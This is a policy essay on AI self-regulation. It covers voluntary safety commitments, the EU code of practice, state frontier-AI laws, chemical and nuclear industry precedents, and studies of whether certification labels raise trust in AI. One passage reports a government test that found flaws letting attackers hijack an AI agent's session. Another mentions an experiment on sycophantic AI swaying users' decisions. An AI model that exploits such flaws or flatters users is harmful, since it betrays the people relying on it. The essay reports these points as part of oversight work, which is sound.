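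French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the most recent effort, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The declaration stayed open to new endorsements. A copy published the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI. The Dutch copy and the host's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian copy does not.

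The signatories agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models, supported by shared technical standards and methods. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to share warnings about serious incidents. Developers promised to build ways to shut down any model under their control, including during training.

Their promise about outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice, so a company that already lets in a few testers could keep the promise without changing anything. The signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this currently adds little because most countries have no such standards for frontier models.

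*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration sets no deadlines or shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary took part in the meeting. The standard format for results is probably the most useful part of the text. If the signatories produced one, the network of national AI institutes could use it whether or not the rest of the declaration had any effect.

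### Letting outsiders test the models

Governments can also test models themselves if developers agree. The American centre signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. Late that year, the centre and the British institute jointly tested a Claude model and OpenAI's o1 before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026.

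This arrangement can work well when the developer wants to know about a problem. In 2025 the American centre examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two security flaws. An attacker could combine them with a known weakness to take control of the agent's session, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. But the agreements do not let the centre block a release, which would matter more if a fix were expensive or would delay an important product.

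President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave voluntary testing a more formal structure. It provides for classified benchmarks and for government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Classified tests would be difficult to turn into an international standard because other countries cannot check them. The 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a much shorter period.

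The centre has stopped publishing its findings, which is partly why outsiders cannot tell how many models have gone through the new process or whether the results have ever changed a company's plans.

Private evaluators can sometimes publish more, within limits that the developer sets. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive internal data but kept the right to remove confidential information from the published version. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers advance faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the important redactions. These terms were better than those METR accepted for its GPT-5 report.

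### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets firms use many of these voluntary practices to comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, academics and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is relevant only to developers of the most capable models.

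Signing the code has practical advantages. The Commission checks a signatory mainly against the code, so the company knows in advance what evidence to prepare. Developers that don't sign must show compliance in another way and can expect more requests for information. The Commission may also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

About two dozen companies had signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU AI Act. No major Chinese developer had signed.

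The safety chapter requires each signatory to write a safety framework and send it to the EU's AI Office. The framework must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the signatory sets its own risk levels and decides in advance which it will accept. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must add safeguards or hold back the model.

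The code is more demanding about how developers test than about the result:

- Evaluations must be scientifically rigorous, and testers must try as hard to draw out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it.
- Testing teams need enough time, and the code gives 20 business days as a guide for most risks and methods.
- Developers must use independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.
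- A report on the model must reach the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market.

The exception for a shortage of evaluators is understandable. To use it, a developer must search early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and tell the AI Office if nobody suitable comes forward. The exception is still a weak point, because a developer that offers low pay or poor access may well get no good applicants.

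The code has already led at least one developer to cover more risks. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which covers harmful manipulation, to explain how its practices fit the EU code and California's law. It is harder for a company to remove a risk from a document written for a regulator than from its own policy, which it can change whenever it likes.

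### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies in full to developers above the same revenue and computing thresholds as the Illinois law. It legally requires these developers to publish their own framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

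California's law requires developers' frameworks to cover certain subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, security and the use of outside assessors, but developers choose their own thresholds and decide whether to use an outside assessor. A developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A promise is therefore binding for as long as the developer keeps it in the framework. This discourages companies from ignoring their own rules, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to keep those rules vague.

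A company's legal duties also depend on which document the law covers. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses separate documents to address legal requirements that exceed or differ from it. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current law, while its governance framework focuses on specific legal duties. Breaking a promise that appears only in a voluntary document might embarrass the company without violating California's law on frameworks.

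New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach from January 2027. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum fines match those in Illinois. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, which may give New York more capacity to question them than it would have under a law that relied mainly on the attorney general.

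California also requires each framework to explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. Companies can currently cite ISO/IEC 42001 or the guidance of the Frontier Model Forum. If ISO or the network of institutes produced a good test for biological risks, a developer would have to explain publicly how it had taken the test into account. If the developer then promised in its framework to use the test, it could be fined for failing to do so.

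## Judging whether self-regulation works

Few of the promises AI firms have made carry a penalty for breaking them. Firms may keep them anyway, because they believe in them or fear bad publicity. But a firm can want an industry rule to succeed and still earn more by breaking it.

### Why a firm might break a rule it supports

Suppose that five AI firms agree on a safety rule. Following it costs a firm $10 million a year. Each firm that complies also makes the public trust the whole industry a little more, which adds $4 million to the income of each of the five, including any that ignore the rule. A firm that complies creates $20 million in income at a cost of $10 million, but it receives only $4 million of that, so it loses $6 million by complying.

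| Other firms that comply | Firm's gain if it complies ($ million) | Firm's gain if it does not ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 |

In every row, the firm is $6 million better off if it breaks the rule. All five firms face the same choice, so none complies and none gains anything. Each would have gained $10 million if all had complied. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

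A penalty of more than $6 million for breaking the rule would solve the problem if violators expect to pay it. If an inspector catches only one violation in four, the penalty has to exceed $24 million to have the same effect. Making compliance easier to verify can therefore work as well as raising the penalty.

Revenue from customers can replace the penalty if customers can tell which firms comply. If each firm that complied earned an extra $7 million from customers who value safety, all five would comply.

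The threat of a law is less reliable, because it works only while every firm expects the others to comply. Suppose that a parliament will pass a law costing each firm $15 million unless all five comply with the rule. If the other four comply, a firm gains $10 million by complying and only $1 million by breaking the rule. But if one firm has already broken it, parliament will pass the law anyway, and each of the others is again better off breaking the rule.

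Firms also differ in how much they have to lose. A famous firm that gained $12 million from its own compliance would comply even if nobody else did. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox give DuPont as an example of a company with so much at stake in its industry's reputation that it would join a voluntary programme regardless of free riders.

The example leaves out some reasons for hope. Executives dislike being shamed in front of their peers, staff absorb new norms, and firms can learn from one another how to do the work more cheaply. It also leaves out the risk, important in AI, that a careful developer may lose customers to a faster one.

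### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

King and Lenox used the American chemical industry to test whether these informal pressures are enough. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

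The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For example, a firm had to keep reducing its waste but could choose by how much, so in principle it could comply by using less office paper. Firms assessed themselves, and the association had never expelled a firm for falling short. One of the association's board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

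King and Lenox used data on the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. They followed 3,606 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Of the firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, which left many non-members for comparison.

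Firms were more likely to join if they were large, well known, or more polluting than others in the same line of business. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members. In some calculations they improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. The study therefore provides no evidence that the programme helped and only weak evidence that it did harm.

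The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, members of Responsible Care kept improving at about their old pace, while non-members began improving faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention to the firms outside it. Without data on non-members, an observer could easily have credited the programme with the fall in emissions.

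The study accounts for only a small part of the variation in firms' progress, and it does not cover accidents or worker safety. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Even so, the study is better evidence than any yet produced about self-regulation in AI, because it measures results and compares participants with non-participants.

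The industry later introduced some of the outside checks that Responsible Care had lacked. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry responded to the research by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modernised management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island that year. As in the chemical industry, one company's accident had damaged the rest. But INPO could put much more pressure on its members.

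The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. It found that about 20 people inspected each nuclear site every two years, over five to six weeks. Many inspectors came from other power companies, so they knew the work, but they could not inspect their own employer's plants. INPO graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president revealed all the grades to the 26 chief executives at a private meeting, and any executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it there.

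The industry's mutual insurer also charged higher premiums for plants with lower ratings, and a company that left INPO risked losing its insurance. INPO reported serious problems to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut a plant down.

The case that made INPO's reputation also shows how much INPO needed the regulator. In December 1984 INPO found declining performance at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, and a year later it inspected the plant again and gave it the lowest grade. Peach Bottom kept running for about 15 more months, until the regulator closed it on 31 March 1987 after reports that operators were sleeping on shift.

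INPO set out this history in a letter to Philadelphia Electric's board, and Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the regulator on the company's behalf. The company's own interviews included an account of everyone in the control room being asleep at once. INPO and a panel it had convened criticised the company's recovery plan and management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

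According to the oil spill commission, nuclear plants have had fewer emergency shutdowns since INPO's early years, and the rate of collective radiation accidents has fallen to a sixth of its level in the 1980s. But every operator belonged to INPO, so there is no comparison group, and the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. INPO probably helped, but nobody can say by how much.

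The offshore oil industry shows what can happen when a trade association both lobbies and writes the rules. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards that the government adopted as regulations, while it lobbied against stricter rules. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that the standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", which almost any operator could meet. From 2004 to 2009, deaths per hour worked were more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, even though many of the same companies operated in both. The commission attributed the gap to differences in culture and regulation.

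### What AI has in common with nuclear power

*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), in which King looks back on this research, lists features that effective programmes share. They use outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation, to discipline members. They also evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and give members a forum for adjusting the rules.

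Frontier AI developers already have such a forum, the Frontier Model Forum, and they are few enough to inspect one another as nuclear operators do. Most nuclear operators of the 1980s had regional monopolies, so they lost little by letting another company's engineers look around. But AI developers compete with one another, and OpenAI would have good reason to keep Google's engineers out of its laboratories. Developers could instead pay for an independent inspectorate with its own permanent staff.

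Penalties would be harder to arrange, because competition law limits how far rivals can punish one another. King and Lenox give this as one reason for the chemical association's gentle approach. Insurers could charge careless developers more, but only if developers needed the insurance. The regulator's role is the easiest to copy, since the EU can already fine developers. A government could also require developers to belong to an inspection scheme, so that they could not escape a bad grade by leaving.

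### How AI firms score against their own promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that made commitments to the Biden administration. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and answered them using what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about three-quarters of them. Many disagreements arose because the commitments were vaguely worded.

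The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that already did more safety work may have been more likely to join the forum, so the gap does not prove that membership improved their behaviour.

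Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average score as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit the lower figure.

A zero means Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so the company may have kept its promise without saying so. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and companies have good reasons to keep some security details secret. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each disclosed enough about security to earn two of the three points, so total silence is hard to justify.

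High scores can also be misleading. Companies averaged 92% on identifying AI-generated sound and pictures, partly because companies whose models produced neither got full marks. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would presumably have done so anyway as advertising. Researchers would need to compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign, as King and Lenox did, to find out whether the promises changed anything.

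The Seoul commitments are easier to check because anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework. In February 2025, when the frameworks were due, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. This is a strict test, as Meta had published a framework by then. Four more companies later joined the commitments. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* has an undated list of six signatories that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Some may have done so since.

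The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI, asks independent experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the best overall grade of the eight companies, a C+. None got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. These grades reflect what the experts think companies should do, so a company could keep all its promises and still get a low grade. After an earlier edition, Google DeepMind replied that its safety work went well beyond what the index captured.

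### Disputes over broken and loosened promises

Several disputes have been about what a promise meant. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a safety document for it. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google, which had described the first release as experimental, replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outsiders, including the British AI Security Institute, had tested the model. The commitments did not set a deadline for publishing test results, so both sides could claim to be right.

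In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's new law on safety frameworks. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop the model from acting against its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, which its tests did not indicate.

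This dispute was more serious than Google's because California can fine a company for breaking its own framework. It also shows why clear wording matters, since the framework restrains OpenAI very little if the company can decide afterwards what an ambiguous clause meant. If a court decides instead, other developers will have a reason to write more clearly or promise less.

In its best-known change, Anthropic openly loosened its self-regulation in February 2026 by dropping its general commitment to pause. It argued that rivals would carry on anyway, which is the free-rider problem as seen by a firm that complies. This argument fits the example of the five firms, but it supports common rules with penalties at least as well as it supports weaker promises.

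### A delay that no rule required

Companies sometimes do more than they have promised. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay's length. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from a model of future progress, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay and other developers did not have to slow down.

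The few days do not include any benefit from the improvements themselves, such as making the next model harder to steal. The delay may also have encouraged other developers to take similar steps. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will make some sacrifice for safety when no rule requires it, but the public can't count on the company to do so again.

### When a firm's own documents become the standard

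In June 2026 Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argued that companies end up setting the standards when public bodies fail to finish theirs. Suppose a law requires "appropriate accuracy" and no standard defines it. A company that sells hiring software still has to document that its product complies, so it chooses a measure of accuracy and an acceptable error rate. If a rejected applicant later sues, the court may have little else to compare the software with, and the company's own choice becomes, in practice, what the law requires.

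The article's American example is Title VII, which prohibits employment discrimination. The law does not specify how to measure unfairness in a hiring test, so federal agencies issued guidelines in 1978. Under their best-known rule of thumb, a test needs scrutiny if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. If 50% of men and 30% of women pass, the ratio is 60%, so the test needs scrutiny. The agencies wrote the guidelines for paper-and-pencil tests, and according to Just Security, nobody has produced an equivalent for machine learning. Employers and their suppliers therefore work out the details themselves.

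The article's other main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax administration used an algorithm to score fraud risk and wrongly accused about 26,000 families, disproportionately those with immigrant backgrounds. No published standard set an acceptable error rate or defined adequate human review, so no outside limit forced the administration to stop.

The Dutch case shows the danger of having no outside limit, but it is weaker evidence that a developer's documents become the law. The tax administration was a public body, and its own rules did not protect it. In 2021 the Dutch privacy regulator fined it €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of data on nationality. Courts and regulators can therefore reject an organisation's own standard when existing law gives them a basis. That is harder when the dispute is technical, such as whether an error rate of 4% is acceptable.

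*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) makes a related argument about tests. In most industries, experts and affected parties agree on a standard before testers check products against it. AI companies often publish the tests first and present them as if they had the authority of a standard. OpenAI, for instance, cites its own evaluations as evidence that it leads on child safety, bias and elections. Each of these tests depends on decisions about which harms matter and how much harm is acceptable, and the company may have made those decisions without consulting anyone affected.

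Formal standards committees also have this problem, since companies and consultancies hold a majority of seats on the European AI committee. Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge that industry has long had an outsized role in standards, and they don't think turning evaluations into formal standards would fully solve the problem. But a committee has to answer written objections and hold a vote, while a company can drop an inconvenient test without explaining why.

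*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) similarly argues that giving providers wide discretion, and industry a large role in writing standards, could weaken the EU AI Act's constraints on AI agents.

Just Security proposes a useful test of any rule, which is whether a regulator can use it to compare a company's conduct with a standard the company did not set. The Chinese limit on unacceptable chatbot answers passes this test, whatever one thinks of its political content. California's law on safety frameworks mostly fails it, because developers choose the thresholds that the state then holds them to.

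### The case for letting firms go first

The main advantage of self-regulation is speed. Companies had safety frameworks before the EU passed the AI Act, and they can replace a test as soon as it becomes too easy for their models. For a new danger, an imperfect company rule is probably better than waiting years for a committee to write a standard.

Companies also employ many of the people who understand the technology. The oil spill commission found that self-policing is common in complex industries partly because experts are scarce and governments struggle to match private salaries. INPO solved this by charging members by the number of reactors they owned and paying staff industry rates. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, roughly ten times what the American government's AI testing centre receives today.

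Expertise does not guarantee good judgment. In 2004 the American securities regulator let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The banks had plenty of experts, but some banks badly underestimated the danger of falling house prices. The regulator's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed".

The strongest argument for letting firms regulate themselves first may be that lawmakers can learn from their attempts. California, New York, Illinois and the EU's code of practice all adopted the safety framework, a format companies had already tried. A legislature that designed its own format in 2022 might well have chosen tests that were useless two years later. But lawmakers also copied a weakness by letting each developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

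This kind of learning depends on outsiders finding out what went wrong. After its inspections, INPO shares lessons with every nuclear operator but removes the name of the plant. AI developers could do the same with failed safeguards and near misses, and give regulators the full version. Lawmakers would then have evidence from several companies when they decide which voluntary practices to make compulsory and where to set the limits.

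## Whether assessment raises trust, and trust raises use

Supporters of compulsory assessment expect it to help business as well as safety. They argue that people will trust an AI system more if somebody has assessed it, and will use it more if they trust it. If assessments don't change people's trust, or if people choose what to use for other reasons, better standards may still prevent harm but will do little for adoption.

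### Who makes the argument

In a December 2025 press release about the network of national AI institutes, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government called public trust "vital to AI adoption". Britain coordinates the network and hopes that AI will bring jobs and growth. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, publishes standards itself. In *AI Standards for Global Impact*, it describes users' trust as vital for acceptance and argues that the lack of standardised testing undermines AI's credibility.

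Voica, Synthesia's head of corporate affairs, writes in *Audits, not essays* that certification to ISO/IEC 42001 significantly sped up sales of the company's AI video software to large firms. He gives no figures, and Synthesia benefits if buyers prefer certified suppliers.

His claim is plausible, but it may have little to do with trust. Synthesia's lawyers and security staff used to spend months answering customers' questions one by one, and with a certificate they can answer many of them at once. A purchasing department can save that time without trusting the product any more than before.

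### Labels and stated trust

Few people will read an audit report, so researchers have mostly tested labels. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, a sample matched to the population by age and gender. Each person chose a low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and a high-stakes one, such as hiring. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. The researchers then described a real Swiss label for digital services, which companies earn by passing an outside audit against 35 criteria. They asked people to rate the AI again as if it had earned the label.

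| Average rating | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high-stakes use | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high-stakes use | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low-stakes use | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low-stakes use | 71.5 | 76.2 |

The same people gave both sets of ratings within about 15 minutes, and there was no comparison group. Some of them probably guessed what the researchers were testing and raised their scores accordingly.

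De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by showing different versions to different people. They ran three experiments with an invented label on fictional AI systems, including one that screens job applications. In the largest, with 846 people representative of the British population, the label raised intention to use the AI by about half a point on a seven-point scale. An earlier experiment with 232 volunteers, recruited through social media and direct messages, found an effect about four times as large. The British result is probably the better guide to the general public.

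Even this result may overstate the benefit of a label. The researchers told the comparison group that the AI "has not received a certification label", which could have made people suspicious. People who had just seen a labelled system also trusted an unlabelled one less than people who had seen no labels did. A company can gain customers from a label whether it makes the company's own product look better or its rivals' products look worse. But if labels mainly move customers from one product to another, total use of AI may not rise.

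In other experiments, labels made little difference. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. Some got a human adviser and the rest got an AI one, which was described in one of three ways: with no mention of quality checks, as certified by TÜV (a German inspection body best known for testing cars), or as mathematically proven to work correctly.

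| Adviser | Average trust (1–5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information on checks | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

None of the differences between the three AI groups was statistically significant. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect on investment, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the verified AI and the one with no information runs from roughly €3,000 less to €12,000 more. But average trust was slightly lower with either kind of assurance, so the results don't support the idea that assurance works by raising trust.

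The wording given to participants may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Tausch and colleagues warned participants that certification of the AI adviser, FinBot, "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". De Almeida and colleagues told theirs that an expert panel had verified that the AI met criteria for trustworthiness. Labels may raise trust mainly when nobody explains their limits, although the studies also differed in other ways.

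It also matters who issues the label. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, but that trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. *Why So Skeptical?*, an experiment with 757 people on website seals, found that a seal could also increase mistrust of the company displaying it among people who were sceptical of the seal. A new, unknown AI certifier therefore can't expect the same response as TÜV, and even TÜV's name made no clear difference to the robo-adviser.

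Labels also seem to matter less once people have used a product. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* is a vendor's summary of an experiment in which 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. It reports that certification at first raised trust and made people less vigilant, but that these effects faded after people had worked with the system. People in the robo-adviser study responded much more strongly to news of gains or losses on their investments than to the certificate. A label might persuade people to try a product, but it probably won't keep them using one that performs badly.

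These experiments tested labels, and their results may not apply to laws. Someone who ignores a label might still feel safer knowing that a regulator can fine the company.

### Whether people can tell a strong label from an empty one

Labels help good products only if people give more weight to the ones backed by better evidence. The robo-adviser study tested whether they do by comparing a certificate with a mathematical proof. Unlike an audit based on samples, a proof can show that software has a certain property for every possible input, for example that it never recommends a risky portfolio to a cautious client. Participants did not trust the adviser with a proof significantly more than the one with a certificate or the one with no information. They did feel they understood the verified adviser better than the one with no information, rating their understanding at 3.30 out of 5, compared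 with 2.95. In the 2024 study of seals, people most wanted mathematical verification, although they understood it least.

A longer label can also raise trust without providing more evidence. De Almeida and colleagues compared a simple label with one that also listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The longer label increased trust by about half a point on a seven-point scale, although people had no way to check whether the AI met any of the requirements.

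People may also misunderstand the words on a label. In interviews with 12 people about the Swiss label, Scharowski and colleagues found that 11 correctly understood its security criteria, but only two found that "fair user interaction" meant what they had expected. The interviewees wanted auditors with no financial ties to the company. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), a later interview study, found that people had mixed preferences between self-certification and certification by an outsider, even though credibility mattered a great deal to them.

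*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an American experiment that is more worrying, because it tested signals that people see every day. A representative sample of 4,927 adults saw AI-generated search answers. Adding references made people trust the answers more, and by the same amount whether the links were real, broken or invented. Highlighting how confident the AI was in each part of an answer made people trust it less, even when some of the highlighting indicated high confidence. A company that wanted only to maximise trust would therefore add references without checking them and not disclose uncertainty.

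### From trust to use

People who trust an AI more tend to say they would rely on it more. In the robo-adviser study, differences in trust accounted for 24% of the variation in how much people invested. But participants appear to have answered the trust questions after choosing the sum, so some may have adjusted their answers to justify their choice. The inheritance they invested was also imaginary, and people may be more careful with real money.

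Surveys have a similar weakness, because they often measure willingness instead of use. *From tools to thieves* (2025), an American survey, asked people how willing they were to rely on information from AI, depend on its decisions, and share their data and feelings with it. Somebody who asks a chatbot for recipes every day but would never tell it a secret could get a fairly low score. De Almeida and colleagues use "adoption" in their title, but they measured the intention to use systems that don't exist.

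Comparing countries doesn't settle the question either. A 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that both trust in AI and use of it were more common in emerging economies than in rich ones. Trust may increase use, but people in emerging economies may also gain more from AI, for example where doctors and tutors are scarce, and so trust it more.

Li and Aral came closer to measuring behaviour. In their short experiment, people with more trust in AI search results clicked on more links and spent less time evaluating the results. This shows how people used a search tool they were given, but not whether they would have chosen it.

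Trust can also change without much change in behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on an AI that flatters users and agrees with them too readily. Warnings about sycophancy lowered different measures of trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did little to stop the AI's advice from influencing people.

A label can raise trust much more than it raises use. Suppose a label persuades 10 people out of 100 to trust a product, and a fifth of those 10 start using it. A survey would show trust rising by 10 percentage points, but use would rise by only two.

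The published figures allow a similar rough calculation. In the robo-adviser study, people whose trust was one point higher on the five-point scale invested about €17,000 more. The Swiss label raised trust in high-stakes AI by 9 points out of 100, or about 0.36 points on a five-point scale. If the whole link between trust and investment were causal, such a label would lead people to invest about €6,000 more of their €100,000. This estimate is generous, because other things, such as general optimism about technology, probably increase both trust and investment.

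A company could run a much better test at little cost by showing its certificate to a random half of the visitors to its website, then recording who signed up and who was still using the product three months later.

### Why people use AI they distrust

More than a billion people use AI, although many people say they distrust it. About 85% of participants in Li and Aral's study had used generative AI, yet on average participants trusted the same search results less if they believed AI had produced them.

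Part of the explanation is that trust and distrust are not exact opposites. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024) had 1,485 people rate trustworthy and untrustworthy AI on a widely used questionnaire, and found that it measured trust and distrust as two separate things. People in the robo-adviser study scored an average of 3.13 out of 5 for trust and 3.95 for mistrust, but they gave their adviser more than half the money, and only 5.6% invested nothing.

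People may also use an AI system they distrust if they find it useful enough, especially when its mistakes are easy to find. A student who thinks a chatbot often gets things wrong may still ask it for ten essay ideas, because rejecting the bad ones takes a minute. Better assessments would hardly change how much this student uses it.

Alternatively, people may come to trust AI by using it. Li and Aral found more trust among frequent users, and Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, found that previous chatbot use was among the factors associated with how concerned Americans were about AI. But people who already trusted AI may have used it more. If use leads to trust, free trials may increase adoption more than certificates do, at least for products whose quality users can judge.

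Distrust may also restrict only the uses that matter most. In the Swiss survey, 74% of people said they would more readily accept an AI's decision in their low-stakes example, and only 18% in their high-stakes one. Someone might let AI choose their music but not diagnose an illness. The Swiss label also had a larger effect on high-stakes uses, which suggests that assessment could help most there. But De Almeida and colleagues found no such difference, so this remains uncertain.

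Sometimes the person affected doesn't choose whether the software is used. If an employer uses it to rank applicants, an applicant can refuse only by giving up the chance of a job. De Almeida and colleagues asked people whether they intended to use such software, but in practice the employer decides. Employers may care about applicants' trust if good candidates stay away. Otherwise, they are likely to pay more attention to cost, accuracy and the risk of a lawsuit.

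### Warranted and unwarranted trust

People's trust in an AI system does not necessarily match how trustworthy it is (Pfeuffer, 2026). Assessment should therefore aim to raise trust in systems that are trustworthy for the task at hand and lower it in those that are not. A government that judges its standards by whether overall trust rose could count them as a success even if people came to trust untrustworthy systems more.

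Suppose 50 of 100 AI products are safe, and two certifiers each assess all 100. A buyer sees only whether a product has a certificate.

| | Strict certifier | Lenient certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Safe products that pass | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Unsafe products that pass | 5 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Share of certified products that are safe | 90% | 53% |

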